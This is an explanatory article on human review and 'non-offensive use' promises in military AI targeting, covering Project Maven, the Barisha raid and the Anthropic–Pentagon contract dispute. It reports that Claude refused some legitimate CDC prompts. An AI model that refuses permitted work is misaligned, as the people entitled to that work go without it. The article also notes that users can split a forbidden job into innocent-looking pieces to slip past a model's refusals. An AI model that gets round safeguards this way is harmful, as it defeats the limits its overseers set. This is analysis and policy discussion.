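# Human review and "non-offensive use" as safeguards in military AI targeting and surveillance

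## What human review of a machine flag involves

Armed forces and intelligence agencies collect more images, recordings and messages than their staff can look at, so they use software to flag the items that deserve a person's attention. The reviewer is the person who accepts or rejects a flag before it goes any further. When outsiders worry about where such software may lead, its sellers and users tend to promise that a human reviews whatever the machine flags and that the system is for "non-offensive use", meaning that nobody will use it for attack. That phrase has no agreed legal definition, and suppliers can interpret it more or less as they like.

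In 2018, Google said that the software it supplied to Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in drone footage, "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only", as 9to5Google reported. Legislators and buyers mostly hear the promise of human review, usually under the name "human in the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, gives examples, including a congressman who wants "a very strong human in the loop" and an IBM explainer that says such arrangements help ensure that a real person is accountable for what an AI system does. The public hears the promise in wartime, as when an American admiral said of the 2026 campaign against Iran that humans always make the final decision to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. *AI military targeting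 may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.

### From an image to a flag

Suppose a drone films a road and a truck drives into view. The footage goes to a detector, a computer-vision model that has learned from many example pictures what certain kinds of object look like from above. It finds only the kinds its developers chose in advance. Maven's initial list had 38, according to a Defense Department statement quoted by 9to5Google. For the truck, the detector outputs a box around some pixels, the word "truck", and a score, say 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher score means a closer match to what the model learned. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that eight in ten such boxes contain trucks; someone would have to check that against real footage.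 The score also applies only to the label. The detector has no information about who is driving or whether anyone may lawfully attack the vehicle.

The detector scores many patches of road, most of them low, so someone picks a threshold, the score at which a detection becomes a flag and appears on an analyst's screen. Google Cloud illustrates the choice with a civilian product, a classifier that grades pictures from very unlikely to very likely to be offensive. A customer who acts on the middle grades as well as the top ones will miss fewer offensive pictures but remove more harmless ones.

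A military unit faces the same trade-off between false alarms and misses. A false alarm is a flag on something the system was not looking for, such as a tractor when it was looking for military trucks. A miss is an item the system was looking for but did not flag. Lowering the threshold for a flag reduces misses but adds false alarms. The base rate is the share of all examined items that are what the system is looking for, such as the share of vehicles filmed by a drone that are military trucks. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It depends on the base rate as well as the detector, so the precision measured on a test range full of military trucks may not hold on a civilian highway.

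Whoever sets the threshold has thus made a decision about the truck before any reviewer sees it. If the truck scores below the threshold, the software does not flag it, and the reviewer has nothing to accept or reject. Reviewing flags can catch false alarms, but finding misses requires someone to also look through footage the software did not flag.

If the truck scores above the line, the box appears. Maven's early users saw the boxes in whatever program they already used to watch drone video, as Lawfare recounts. Many now see them in the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven and that the US military uses to combine intelligence and manage targets. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the boxes there are yellow and human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels. In the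 narrowest sense, human review means that an analyst looks at the picture and clicks to agree that it shows a truck.

### From a flag to a strike

American officers call the rest of the sequence find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The formula goes back to a 1996 speech in which the Air Force's chief of staff predicted that within a few decades his service would be able to find, follow and target anything moving on the planet. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on joint targeting (2018) specifies each step's inputs and required outputs.

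The accepted flag belongs to the *find* stage. The manual's term for it is an "emerging target", a detection that merits evaluation, though nobody may yet know how likely it is to be a real target. Staff can take the truck forward at once, pass it to a slower planning process, discard it, put it on the list of things not to strike, or keep looking, an option that is easy to overlook. A reviewer whose screen offers only "accept" and "reject" has fewer choices than the doctrine allows.

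To *fix* the truck, operators turn more sensors on it to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. This step has to yield positive identification, which the Joint Chiefs define as identification derived from observing and analyzing the target's characteristics. Operators can identify the truck by eye or by other methods, such as its electronic signals. At this step, the software mostly brings data together. According to CSIS, the Maven Smart System puts drone video, radar and signals intelligence on a single map, so that an analyst can compare them without changing programs. To *track* the truck, operators keep it under observation, and if the sensors lose it, the staff will probably have to fix it again. Vision models can do much of this tracking. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the kinds of system that the label covers, describes another Palantir product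 whose models detect and track vehicles in this way.

Most of the judgment happens in the step called *target*. By this point the accepted flag on the truck has become a target nomination, a formal proposal to attack a particular person, object or place. Operations staff validate the nomination by checking whether the truck meets the commander's criteria, whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and whether any restriction protects the truck. They then estimate the harm to people and things nearby, choose a weapon, and seek approval from the commander or someone with delegated authority. An algorithm in the Maven Smart System proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out the strike, and CSIS describes users comparing them by time to strike, distance and fuel. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how an Army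 corps developed the system, found that it also carries the request up the chain of command.

In the *engage* step, the order to attack goes out. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user can give it from the same interface. Under the manual, staff keep checking the target's identity until the attack and during it, because the scene may change. A bus may pull up behind the truck, for example. In the *assess* step, analysts use fresh footage to judge whether the weapon hit and what it damaged, and they may recommend a second attack. The software supplies the feeds and stores the results. A confirmed hit shows that the weapon reached the truck, but not that the analyst was right about the truck.

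The commander often approves a strike earlier than this order of events suggests. For planned targets, the commander approves, rejects or amends a whole prioritized list beforehand, and the six steps then mostly confirm decisions people have already made. For a fleeting target, the manual allows a much shorter decision process. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may go through all six steps by itself, with what the Joint Chiefs call "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". An official who says that a human approved the strike could mean either arrangement.

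### Which human, and which loop

At least three people have now dealt with the truck. The image analyst saw the footage and the yellow box. The targeting officer saw a location, a choice of weapons and an estimate of the damage. The commander may have seen much less, since the Joint Chiefs tell targeting staff to condense long target folders into briefs. The software can widen these differences. Probasco notes that the Maven Smart System restricts data and adapts the screen to each user's role or clearance. The commander, who knows what is at stake, may therefore never see the frame, and the analyst who could have told a farm truck from a military one may never learn that the truck became a target. Each of the three can also reasonably assume that one of the others did the checking.

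The usual terms describe where "the human" stands in relation to a loop, meaning the course of a decision, and do not distinguish between these people. A human is in the loop if nothing proceeds until a person approves it, on the loop if the system proceeds unless a person stops it, and out of the loop if the system proceeds with no human input. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied the three terms to weapons, and treated a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to make a real difference. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons calls a weapon with a human on the loop a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" (Human Rights Watch 2013).

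DiNapoli would like the Pentagon to drop the terms, partly because whether a person is in or on the loop depends on where one draws the loop. His example is a car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front. The driver is in the loop if it covers all of driving, including the decision to switch the system on, but merely on the loop if it covers only the control of speed and distance. The same is true of the truck. If the loop is the strike, the commander is in it, even without having seen the picture. If the loop is the labeling of images, the analyst is in it and the commander is not. If the loop is the choice of which footage anybody looks at, no human is in it for anything below the threshold. All three descriptions can be true of one system at the same time. DiNapoli's other complaint, perhaps the more damaging, is that the terms describe where a person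 stands but set no standard for how much that person has to contribute.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The software in the truck's story finds, ranks and recommends, but a person makes the formal decision. That makes it a decision-support system, which is also what Probasco calls the Maven Smart System. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Such weapons are not new. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* mentions automated air defenses, which complete an engagement without human intervention but within narrow limits that a human set beforehand. Wood and colleagues add anti-ship missiles that can pick out a particular vessel from a group.

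Wood and colleagues describe decision support as ranging from products that process intelligence, such as software for translating and summarizing intercepted Russian speech, to systems that nominate targets, such as Israel's Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures. They observe that both kinds can make exactly the same mistake, but with different stakes. They also think that decision support and autonomous weapons go wrong in different ways. With the more limited kinds of autonomous weapon, the main worry is whether the machine is reliable and predictable. Decision support leaves a person to act on the output, so the worry shifts to how the advice affects that person, who may take a recommendation for granted or use it to offload a decision that ought to weigh on them.

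Most military AI in use seems to be decision support, partly because armies are short of analysts. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to CSIS, there were consistently more cameras recording than trained people to watch them, and software can help review footage without controlling a weapon. It also fits into existing approval procedures, so a commander can adopt it without giving up the decision to fire. Many autonomous weapons, by contrast, are decades old and fairly simple, and contain little that anyone would now call AI. A proper count would be better evidence, and the closest thing to one is a congressional watchdog's review, described in WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, and the ten in the review include both weapons and tools, with tasks such as identifying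 targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

The boundary between the two kinds can also shift. Wood and colleagues describe Ukrainian firms selling modules that let a drone finish its attack alone after jamming cuts the link to its operator. A detector that flags trucks for an analyst could, with some engineering, also guide such a drone, and its bounding box and confidence score might look the same.

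### The questions to ask

Someone judging the two promises in a particular case can work through these questions in order. An early answer sometimes settles the matter. For example, if the flags go straight into target nominations, careful review by an analyst doesn't make their use non-offensive.

1. What do people use the output for? A box around a truck may feed a traffic count or a strike.
2. If a customer breaks the supplier's limits, who would find out, and could they stop it?
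3. What do the law and military rules require the human to do, and which human do they mean?
4. What does the reviewer actually receive: how many flags, how many of them correct, and how much time for each?
5. How often do people in that position catch the machine's errors, and how often do they throw out advice that was right?
6. What happened when armed forces relied on such review in war?
7. Does review work differently in surveillance, where a flag may lead to a search or an arrest instead of a strike?
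8. How would one set up the review, and audit it afterwards, so that a failure comes to light?

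## Telling analysis from targeting

In March 2018, after Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a company spokesperson said the software flagged images for human review and was only for non-offensive uses. Google could vouch for the flagging because its engineers could see what the software did. Whether the uses would be non-offensive depended on the Pentagon and on what the spokesperson meant by "non-offensive".

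### Google's contract

Vanian (2018) reported in *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* that the Pentagon was using TensorFlow, Google's free software for building machine-learning models, to pick out objects such as trucks in drone video. A spokesperson said the Pentagon would do this only "on unclassified data".

Google's work went further than that. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of the 2026 history *Project Maven*, said that Google Cloud worked on both the algorithms to identify and classify objects in drone footage and a display for the results. She said Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, hoped the display would become "a kind of Google Earth for war", showing coordinates found by AI, with other intelligence attached. Someone who only wants to know what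 is in a picture has little need for coordinates. Cukor had also been fairly open about his aims, saying in July 2017, eight months before Google's statement, that people and computers would work together "to increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", as Vanian reported.

More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* quotes the letter's best-known line, that Google "should not be in the business of war". This objection is broader than a complaint about drone strikes, because someone who holds it can accept that the software only labels pictures and still oppose Google's involvement. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that several engineers resigned.

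Google decided in 2018 not to renew the contract. Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that Google's algorithms supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them, with a different company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. The spokesperson's remark about unclassified data may have been accurate for the pictures used in development, but it did not address where the finished models would run.

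### The pledge that followed

In its AI principles, published in June 2018, Google said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technology whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injuring them. It also ruled out surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms. The company said it would keep working with governments and the military in other areas.

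Neither clause would clearly have excluded Maven. A lawyer for the company could have argued that the principal purpose of a truck detector is to find trucks, and that it facilitates injury only indirectly, since other people decide whether to fire. An employee who had signed the letter could have argued the opposite from the same words. The surveillance clause was just as ambiguous, because filming a road in a war zone may well be within accepted norms.

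Google removed both clauses in February 2025. The principles that replaced them refer to appropriate human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google thus dropped its explicit limits on use but kept a version of its promise about human involvement. A year later, it was a candidate to supply Maven again. Newsmax reported that the Pentagon had named Google, OpenAI and xAI as possible replacements for Anthropic, after refusing to accept Anthropic's limits on the use of its model.

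### Three meanings of "non-offensive"

Three people can use the same truck detector, set to the same detection threshold, for different purposes. An intelligence analyst uses it to find an enemy supply truck to attack. The commander of a friendly convoy uses it with a drone flying ahead to spot any vehicle parked by the road, because it may hold a bomb. An officer compiling the no-strike list uses it to look for trucks coming and going at an aid warehouse, so that nobody bombs the warehouse.

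"Non-offensive" could describe the software's function. A program that labels images doesn't attack anything, and the Maven team liked to present the technology this way. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Manson described a presentation that used a James Bond motorcycle chase, with labels popping up for the motorbike, the baskets and the marketplace. The advantage of defining the term by function is that the supplier can check whether the software qualifies. But all three uses qualify, including the attack on the supply truck, and so would nearly everything else short of the weapon itself. Even software that ranks targets or matches a bomber to a target would qualify, because it only produces lists or suggestions.

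"Non-offensive" could instead refer to distance from the weapon, so that a flag qualifies if enough other steps lie between it and the shot. The supply truck flag qualifies, at least on paper, because staff still have to fix the truck, track it, validate the nomination and get approval. In the convoy, a gunner in the lead vehicle may fire within seconds of an alert, so the most defensive of the three uses looks like the most offensive. The no-strike officer seems to be furthest from any weapon, but targeting staff may treat a building that is not on the list as clear to attack, so a miss by the detector can be lethal.

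The distance between analysis and targeting can also shrink without any change to the detector. Drawing on reporting in 2023 and 2024, Manson counted six points in a decision cycle at which a human took part. She told Hendrix that with the Maven Smart System, computers were replacing the human at three of these points, and the human was becoming a supervisor at a fourth. The remaining human steps may be quick. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'" A supplier that counted the human steps when it signed the contract would have had the wrong number a few years later.

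Defining the word by the customer's purpose gives the most natural results. The analyst intends an attack, while the convoy commander and the no-strike officer do not. But the supplier has to trust what the customer says its purpose is, and that purpose can change during a mission. If the drone finds a parked truck that seems to hold a bomb, the convoy commander may call in an aircraft to destroy it. Most people would call that self-defense, but it is still an attack under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offense or in defense. A supplier could therefore keep a promise of non-offensive use under this definition while its software regularly helped to kill people.

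Google's 2018 weapons clause combined a test of intent ("principal purpose") with a test of how close the technology was to the harm ("directly"). Google may have wanted the clause to be flexible, but as a result an outsider could not have used it to tell whether the company was keeping its word.

### From labeled video to a target workbench

Maven's history shows how much the use of an output can change from what was first intended. The simple demonstration that won over the Pentagon's leadership used a model that a startup had trained on unclassified drone video for $120,000. It put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work approved the project in April 2017. By the end of that year, special operators in Somalia had the first algorithms, and during 2018 Maven reached more than 60 sites. According to Kraus, the algorithms were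 by then also analyzing text, photographs, security cameras and footage from blimps. Most of the people who received the output were analysts watching a screen.

In 2018 Cukor also began working with Palantir and others on Maven's own display, which became the Maven Smart System. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor's larger aim was to go around the intelligence staff and "deliver AI straight to operations". In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for targeting. In one exercise that year the software identified a tank in satellite images, a person approved it, and the system signaled a HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, to fire. The whole process took 743 minutes. Accounts differ on whether the tank was a dummy or a decommissioned one.

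After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the same corps used Maven to find Russian targets. By May it was frequently passing the Ukrainians "points of interest", as it called them, which often contained an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. Kraus explains that the Americans chose the name to avoid implying that they were fighting Russia directly. They sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day. Like "non-offensive", the phrase described the output but not how the recipient would use it, which in this case was to fire rockets.

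In an exercise in early 2023, Maven passed a target through an air operations center to a B-52, which dropped live bombs on it. By February 2024, American forces had used the system to help narrow down targets for more than 85 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. The process still began with a detector drawing boxes around objects, but operators could then use a tool called the Target Workbench to approve or reject targets, prioritize them and send messages directly to weapons systems.

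Officials said publicly in Maven's early years that it had nothing to do with targeting, but Manson told Hendrix that she could trace "quite robustly" that targeting was the intention. Much of her evidence comes from interviews years later with people who built the system and are proud of it, and they may remember the project as more planned than it was. Kraus similarly worries that Manson may sometimes have received a curated view. But Cukor's remark about weapon systems dates from 2017, when officials were still saying that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. Manson is probably right that the project's leaders intended it for targeting from the beginning, though that does not show that everyone at Google knew.

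### The van at Barisha

On the night of October 26, 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Nobody disputes that during the raid American forces fired from the air on a van carrying three men, that two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died, or that their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right hand.

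Maven's part in the story became public only in 2026. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, credits Manson's book with revealing it. Shabibi writes that most American surveillance was pointed at the compound when Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. He places this detection in the middle of Barakat's story and calls what followed an AI-powered attack on him, but says only that Maven detected "a vehicle". There may have been others, since NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) quotes the general in command calling the van "one of the vehicles that displayed hostile intent". The vehicle Maven detected was likely Barakat's van, but this is not established. Several contractors supplied Maven's models, so there is no reason to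 attribute the detection to Google.

Barakat told NPR that he and his two companions were unarmed farm laborers driving home from work at an olive press, and that they noticed nothing unusual until something hit them. Analysis of photographs of the shrapnel and the van supported his account when NPR (2019) first published it, but the account does not concern software.

The Pentagon disputes who the men were and how they behaved. Its spokesman told NPR in 2020 that a helicopter fired warning shots and that the van accelerated toward it. After the helicopter hit the van, the men got out and ran toward the compound without raising their hands. Investigators classified them as enemy combatants, although the men had not opened fire and the military had found no evidence of weapons.

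NPR later sued for the investigators' confidential report, which *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes. The investigators wrote that at 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach an intersection where American forces had just engaged combatants. The van turned toward the compound and drove about 165 meters without anyone trying to ward it off. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 meters in front of it. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react. A pilot thought secondary explosions showed there were weapons on board. The investigators could not say what had exploded, and they never contacted Barakat.

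They also discounted photographs of the wreck partly because the files lacked metadata, the embedded record of when and where a picture was taken. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, written by an Airwars staff member, found no demand for metadata in 93 earlier requests for information the military had sent Airwars. Airwars had submitted evidence in the case and so has a stake in it, but the comparison is easy to check. The military opened a second review and said it was almost finished, according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024). Shabibi reports that the military never released the results.

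Suppose the van was the vehicle Maven found. The flag was then correct, because there was a vehicle on the road, and a reviewer asked to confirm the label would have been right to accept it. But the label did not cover who was in the van, which was what mattered. The detection could still be called non-offensive under any of the three definitions: by function, because the software had only labeled an image; by distance, because a commander and an aircrew stood between the flag and the rockets that killed two men; and by purpose, because the Pentagon's whole defense is that its forces were protecting themselves, much like the convoy commander.

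This doesn't show that Maven caused their deaths. Ground troops were a few hundred meters down the road and might have spotted the van anyway, perhaps later and with less time to think. An early flag could even have helped if someone had used the extra seconds to warn the driver properly.

### The case for the distinction

That last possibility is the best argument available to people who supply image analysis but want no part in attacks. Armed forces often kill civilians because they misread what they see. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who led several studies of civilian casualties, told NPR that he would characterize Barisha as a case of this kind, in which forces see a vehicle and mistakenly believe it is a threat. Better analysis could prevent some of these mistakes, and a company's refusal to provide it does not stop the strikes.

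A member of the Maven team made this argument about the 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul, in which Maven played no part. He wrote that they would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project. Nobody can check this claim, and he had an obvious interest in believing it. The troops in Kabul already knew they were looking at a car, so a box labeled "car" would not have helped them, though software that detected children nearby might have. Kraus thinks that AI can clearly save lives by spotting civilians whom people overlook, but that its net effect on civilian deaths is unclear, partly because commanders may order more strikes if targeting takes fewer resources. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia.

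Most intelligence never leads to a strike. A detector may label every truck on a highway, but an army will attack very few of them. The wider Maven system has shown commanders where their people were during the evacuation of Kabul, tracked supplies after a typhoon in Alaska, and followed public opinion in Ukraine to help decide where support would do the most good. A company that refused all work that might conceivably contribute to an attack would have to refuse these uses too, and most weather forecasting and mapping.

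This is a good reason to keep some distinction between analysis and targeting. It gives less support to Google's statement that the software is for "non-offensive uses only". If one flag in ten thousand leads to a strike, the software is mostly for other things, but the word "only" makes the statement false. The examples also suggest that the distinction depends on how a product is used, so nobody can draw it by inspecting the detector.

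### Who receives the output next?

A more useful test is who receives the output next and what they may do with it. If that person may only count trucks, write a report or ask for more footage, the use is analysis. It is targeting if they may nominate a target, pass coordinates to a gun crew or call in an aircraft, whatever the supplier calls it. The test depends on what the person's orders and software allow, which someone can look up, unlike the customer's intentions.

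The test works reasonably well on the harder cases. Ukrainian forces received the points of interest and could fire on them, so that was targeting. The convoy commander can order troops to shoot, so that is targeting too, even if everyone agrees it is defensive. Some suppliers will dislike this result, but it is a correct warning that a false alarm there can kill someone. The no-strike officer can only protect the warehouse, but when the detector finds nothing at a site, others may take that as permission to strike.

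At Barisha, if Shabibi is right, the flag reached a commander who could call in an attack at once. It was less clear whether Google's work in 2018 was analysis or targeting. Its flags usually went to analysts watching drone video, but some of those analysts were supporting live raids and could alert the troops to what they saw.

If the output goes into a database first, the question applies to everyone who can search it. Someone also has to ask it again whenever the customer connects the software to something new, because the answer can change. In 2018 a supplier could have said honestly that its boxes went to people watching video, but by 2020 a box could lead to the use of a rocket launcher. The answer should include a job and a list of permitted actions. "Analysts" is not enough, because an analyst in a targeting cell may be allowed to nominate the truck as a target.

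## Checking whether a supplier can enforce its limits

Suppose the company that sells the truck detector limits who can receive its output. The contract lets analysts count trucks and write reports, but forbids them to pass a flagged truck to a targeting cell. An analyst later does so anyway. The limit only matters if the contract clearly makes this a breach, the company finds out, and it has a way to stop the next breach and can bear the consequences of using it. Otherwise, the limit depends on the customer's goodwill.

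A supplier's limits are harder to enforce on a classified network, where its staff usually can't see what the customer is doing. The best-documented case is the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the large language model Claude. Anthropic sued, and the court records show what the company could see and stop.

### The two limits

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon, which had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. The policy was looser than Anthropic's commercial one and permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*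 (2026) also lists weapons development as a permitted use. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Both limits allow some offensive use. Under these two limits alone, an officer could ask Claude to read through a day's flags, nominate twenty trucks and draft the strike requests, as long as a person then decided whether to attack.

The limit on autonomous warfare is the clearer of the two. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit describes the kind of use at issue as one in which Claude identifies an object as a military target, determines that it meets the criteria for attack, and launches the strike. The phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" leaves unclear whether the ban also covers a weapon with a human on the loop, whose operator might have ten seconds to cancel the strike.

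"Mass surveillance" is vaguer, because the phrase doesn't specify how many Americans must be surveilled. An agency could run a thousand searches that each look ordinary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft contract language for three months and might have agreed on better definitions, but Anthropic would still have needed a way to detect violations.

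### What Anthropic could see

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a reduced version of these safeguards, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot read the scores or the prompts. Lin treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude, and that its usage policy is a purely contractual limit it has no technical means of enforcing.

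This is reasonable because the prompts may contain secrets. Government staff could review the scores and report breaches, but then the customer would be checking itself.

That left Anthropic to rely on what other people told it. In January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that they used Claude in the operation and that Anthropic then asked about the Pentagon's use of it. The Pentagon says that an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to one of its software vendors. Lin noted that the record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job, the legality of the operation, or something else.

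Nobody seems to have broken a limit. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Michael wrote that the terms of service clearly permitted it, yet he listed the executive's question among his reasons for calling Anthropic a security risk. The D.C. Circuit also counted the episode against the company, describing it as a dispute over whether the contract barred the use, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. Anthropic had almost no way to learn how the military used its product except by asking. Other suppliers will probably ask fewer questions if asking can count against them.

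### What Anthropic could stop

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* reports that Anthropic told the appeals court it had no such control. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test on realistic prompts before approving it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

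Anthropic can still train Claude, before delivering it, to refuse some requests. For example, it trains the model not to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and to follow written principles that it calls a constitution. These refusals work on a classified network without any connection to the supplier. The D.C. Circuit found that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, an incident that the government's lawyers cited repeatedly. The agency was using the commercial version, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. For classified work, Anthropic fine-tuned a model to suit the environment, according to a sworn statement summarized in *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules*.

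Refusals would probably be a poor way to enforce the two limits, because a model can only respond to the information it receives. A request for help growing a dangerous pathogen looks suspicious whoever sends it, but a request to rank forty trucks by military value may not show whether an officer will check the ranking or another program will send it straight to an armed drone. A request to summarize one person's messages looks the same whether it is the first such request or the millionth. A model trained to refuse might catch a user who states a forbidden purpose, but not one who splits the job into innocent-looking pieces.

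Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, took a different view. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Lin's description seems more accurate for these two limits. Katsas has a stronger case that the Pentagon could not be sure in advance what Claude would refuse.

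A supplier can also require the customer to ask permission before exceeding a limit. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. Such a call would have let Anthropic learn of the use and refuse it, but only if the officer chose to call. Michael's objection is understandable, since a commander with a few minutes to act may not have time to do so.

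### What "all lawful uses" adds

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told the company to remove all its restrictions and let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. The Pentagon's demand came before the Venezuelan operation, so questions about that operation cannot have caused it, although the Congressional Research Service presents the demand as a result of Anthropic's questions about how the Pentagon was using Claude.

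On January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth (the Defense Department now also calls itself the Department of War) ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The order also applied to Anthropic's competitors Google, OpenAI and xAI, which, like Anthropic, had each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon reportedly asked other AI companies to permit any lawful use too. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a veto.

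OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published and Lin describes. Amodei had just lost the business to a rival, so his opinion should carry somewhat less weight. Whether he was right depends on what the layer can block on a classified network, whether OpenAI can tell when it blocks something, and whether the Pentagon can have it removed. Some employees of OpenAI and Google were uneasy enough to file a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

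The law binds the Pentagon whether or not a contract mentions it. A clause that permits all lawful uses therefore removes the supplier's own limits without adding new ones. At most, it may let the supplier claim breach of contract if the Pentagon breaks the law. To make that claim, the supplier would have to learn of the use and persuade someone other than the Pentagon's lawyers that it was illegal.

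The law also leaves room for much of what Anthropic wanted to rule out. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons sets up an approval process for autonomous weapons but does not ban them. The Pentagon can change the directive on its own, as long as it notifies the defense committees in Congress within 30 days. Congress has not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service. Anthropic also complained that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A supplier that agrees to "all lawful uses" therefore accepts any use the law allows, including uses that become legal later.

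"Lawful" has advantages as a standard. Military lawyers already know how to apply it, courts can interpret it, and it is the same for every supplier. If ten companies had ten different usage policies, an officer would have trouble keeping track of what each program may be used for. These are reasons for the Pentagon to prefer the clause, but they give outsiders no additional assurance about how the Pentagon will use the software.

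### What it cost to refuse

A supplier that cannot see or block a use can still threaten to leave. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch vendors if it wanted to. Google had left Maven in much the same way.

The Pentagon would not let Anthropic simply withdraw. On February 24, Hegseth told the company that its concerns were "understandable", but gave it three days to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's affiliates, or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

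Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Military use of Claude did not end immediately, because Hegseth also said that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, a period that included part of the campaign against Iran.

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. These are Anthropic's own estimates, and it had an incentive to make them large. Even so, a company that would give up $200 million for a principle might not give up billions. By refusing, Anthropic could only keep Claude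 out of the two uses. It could not stop the Pentagon from buying another company's model for them.

### Two rulings on two statutes

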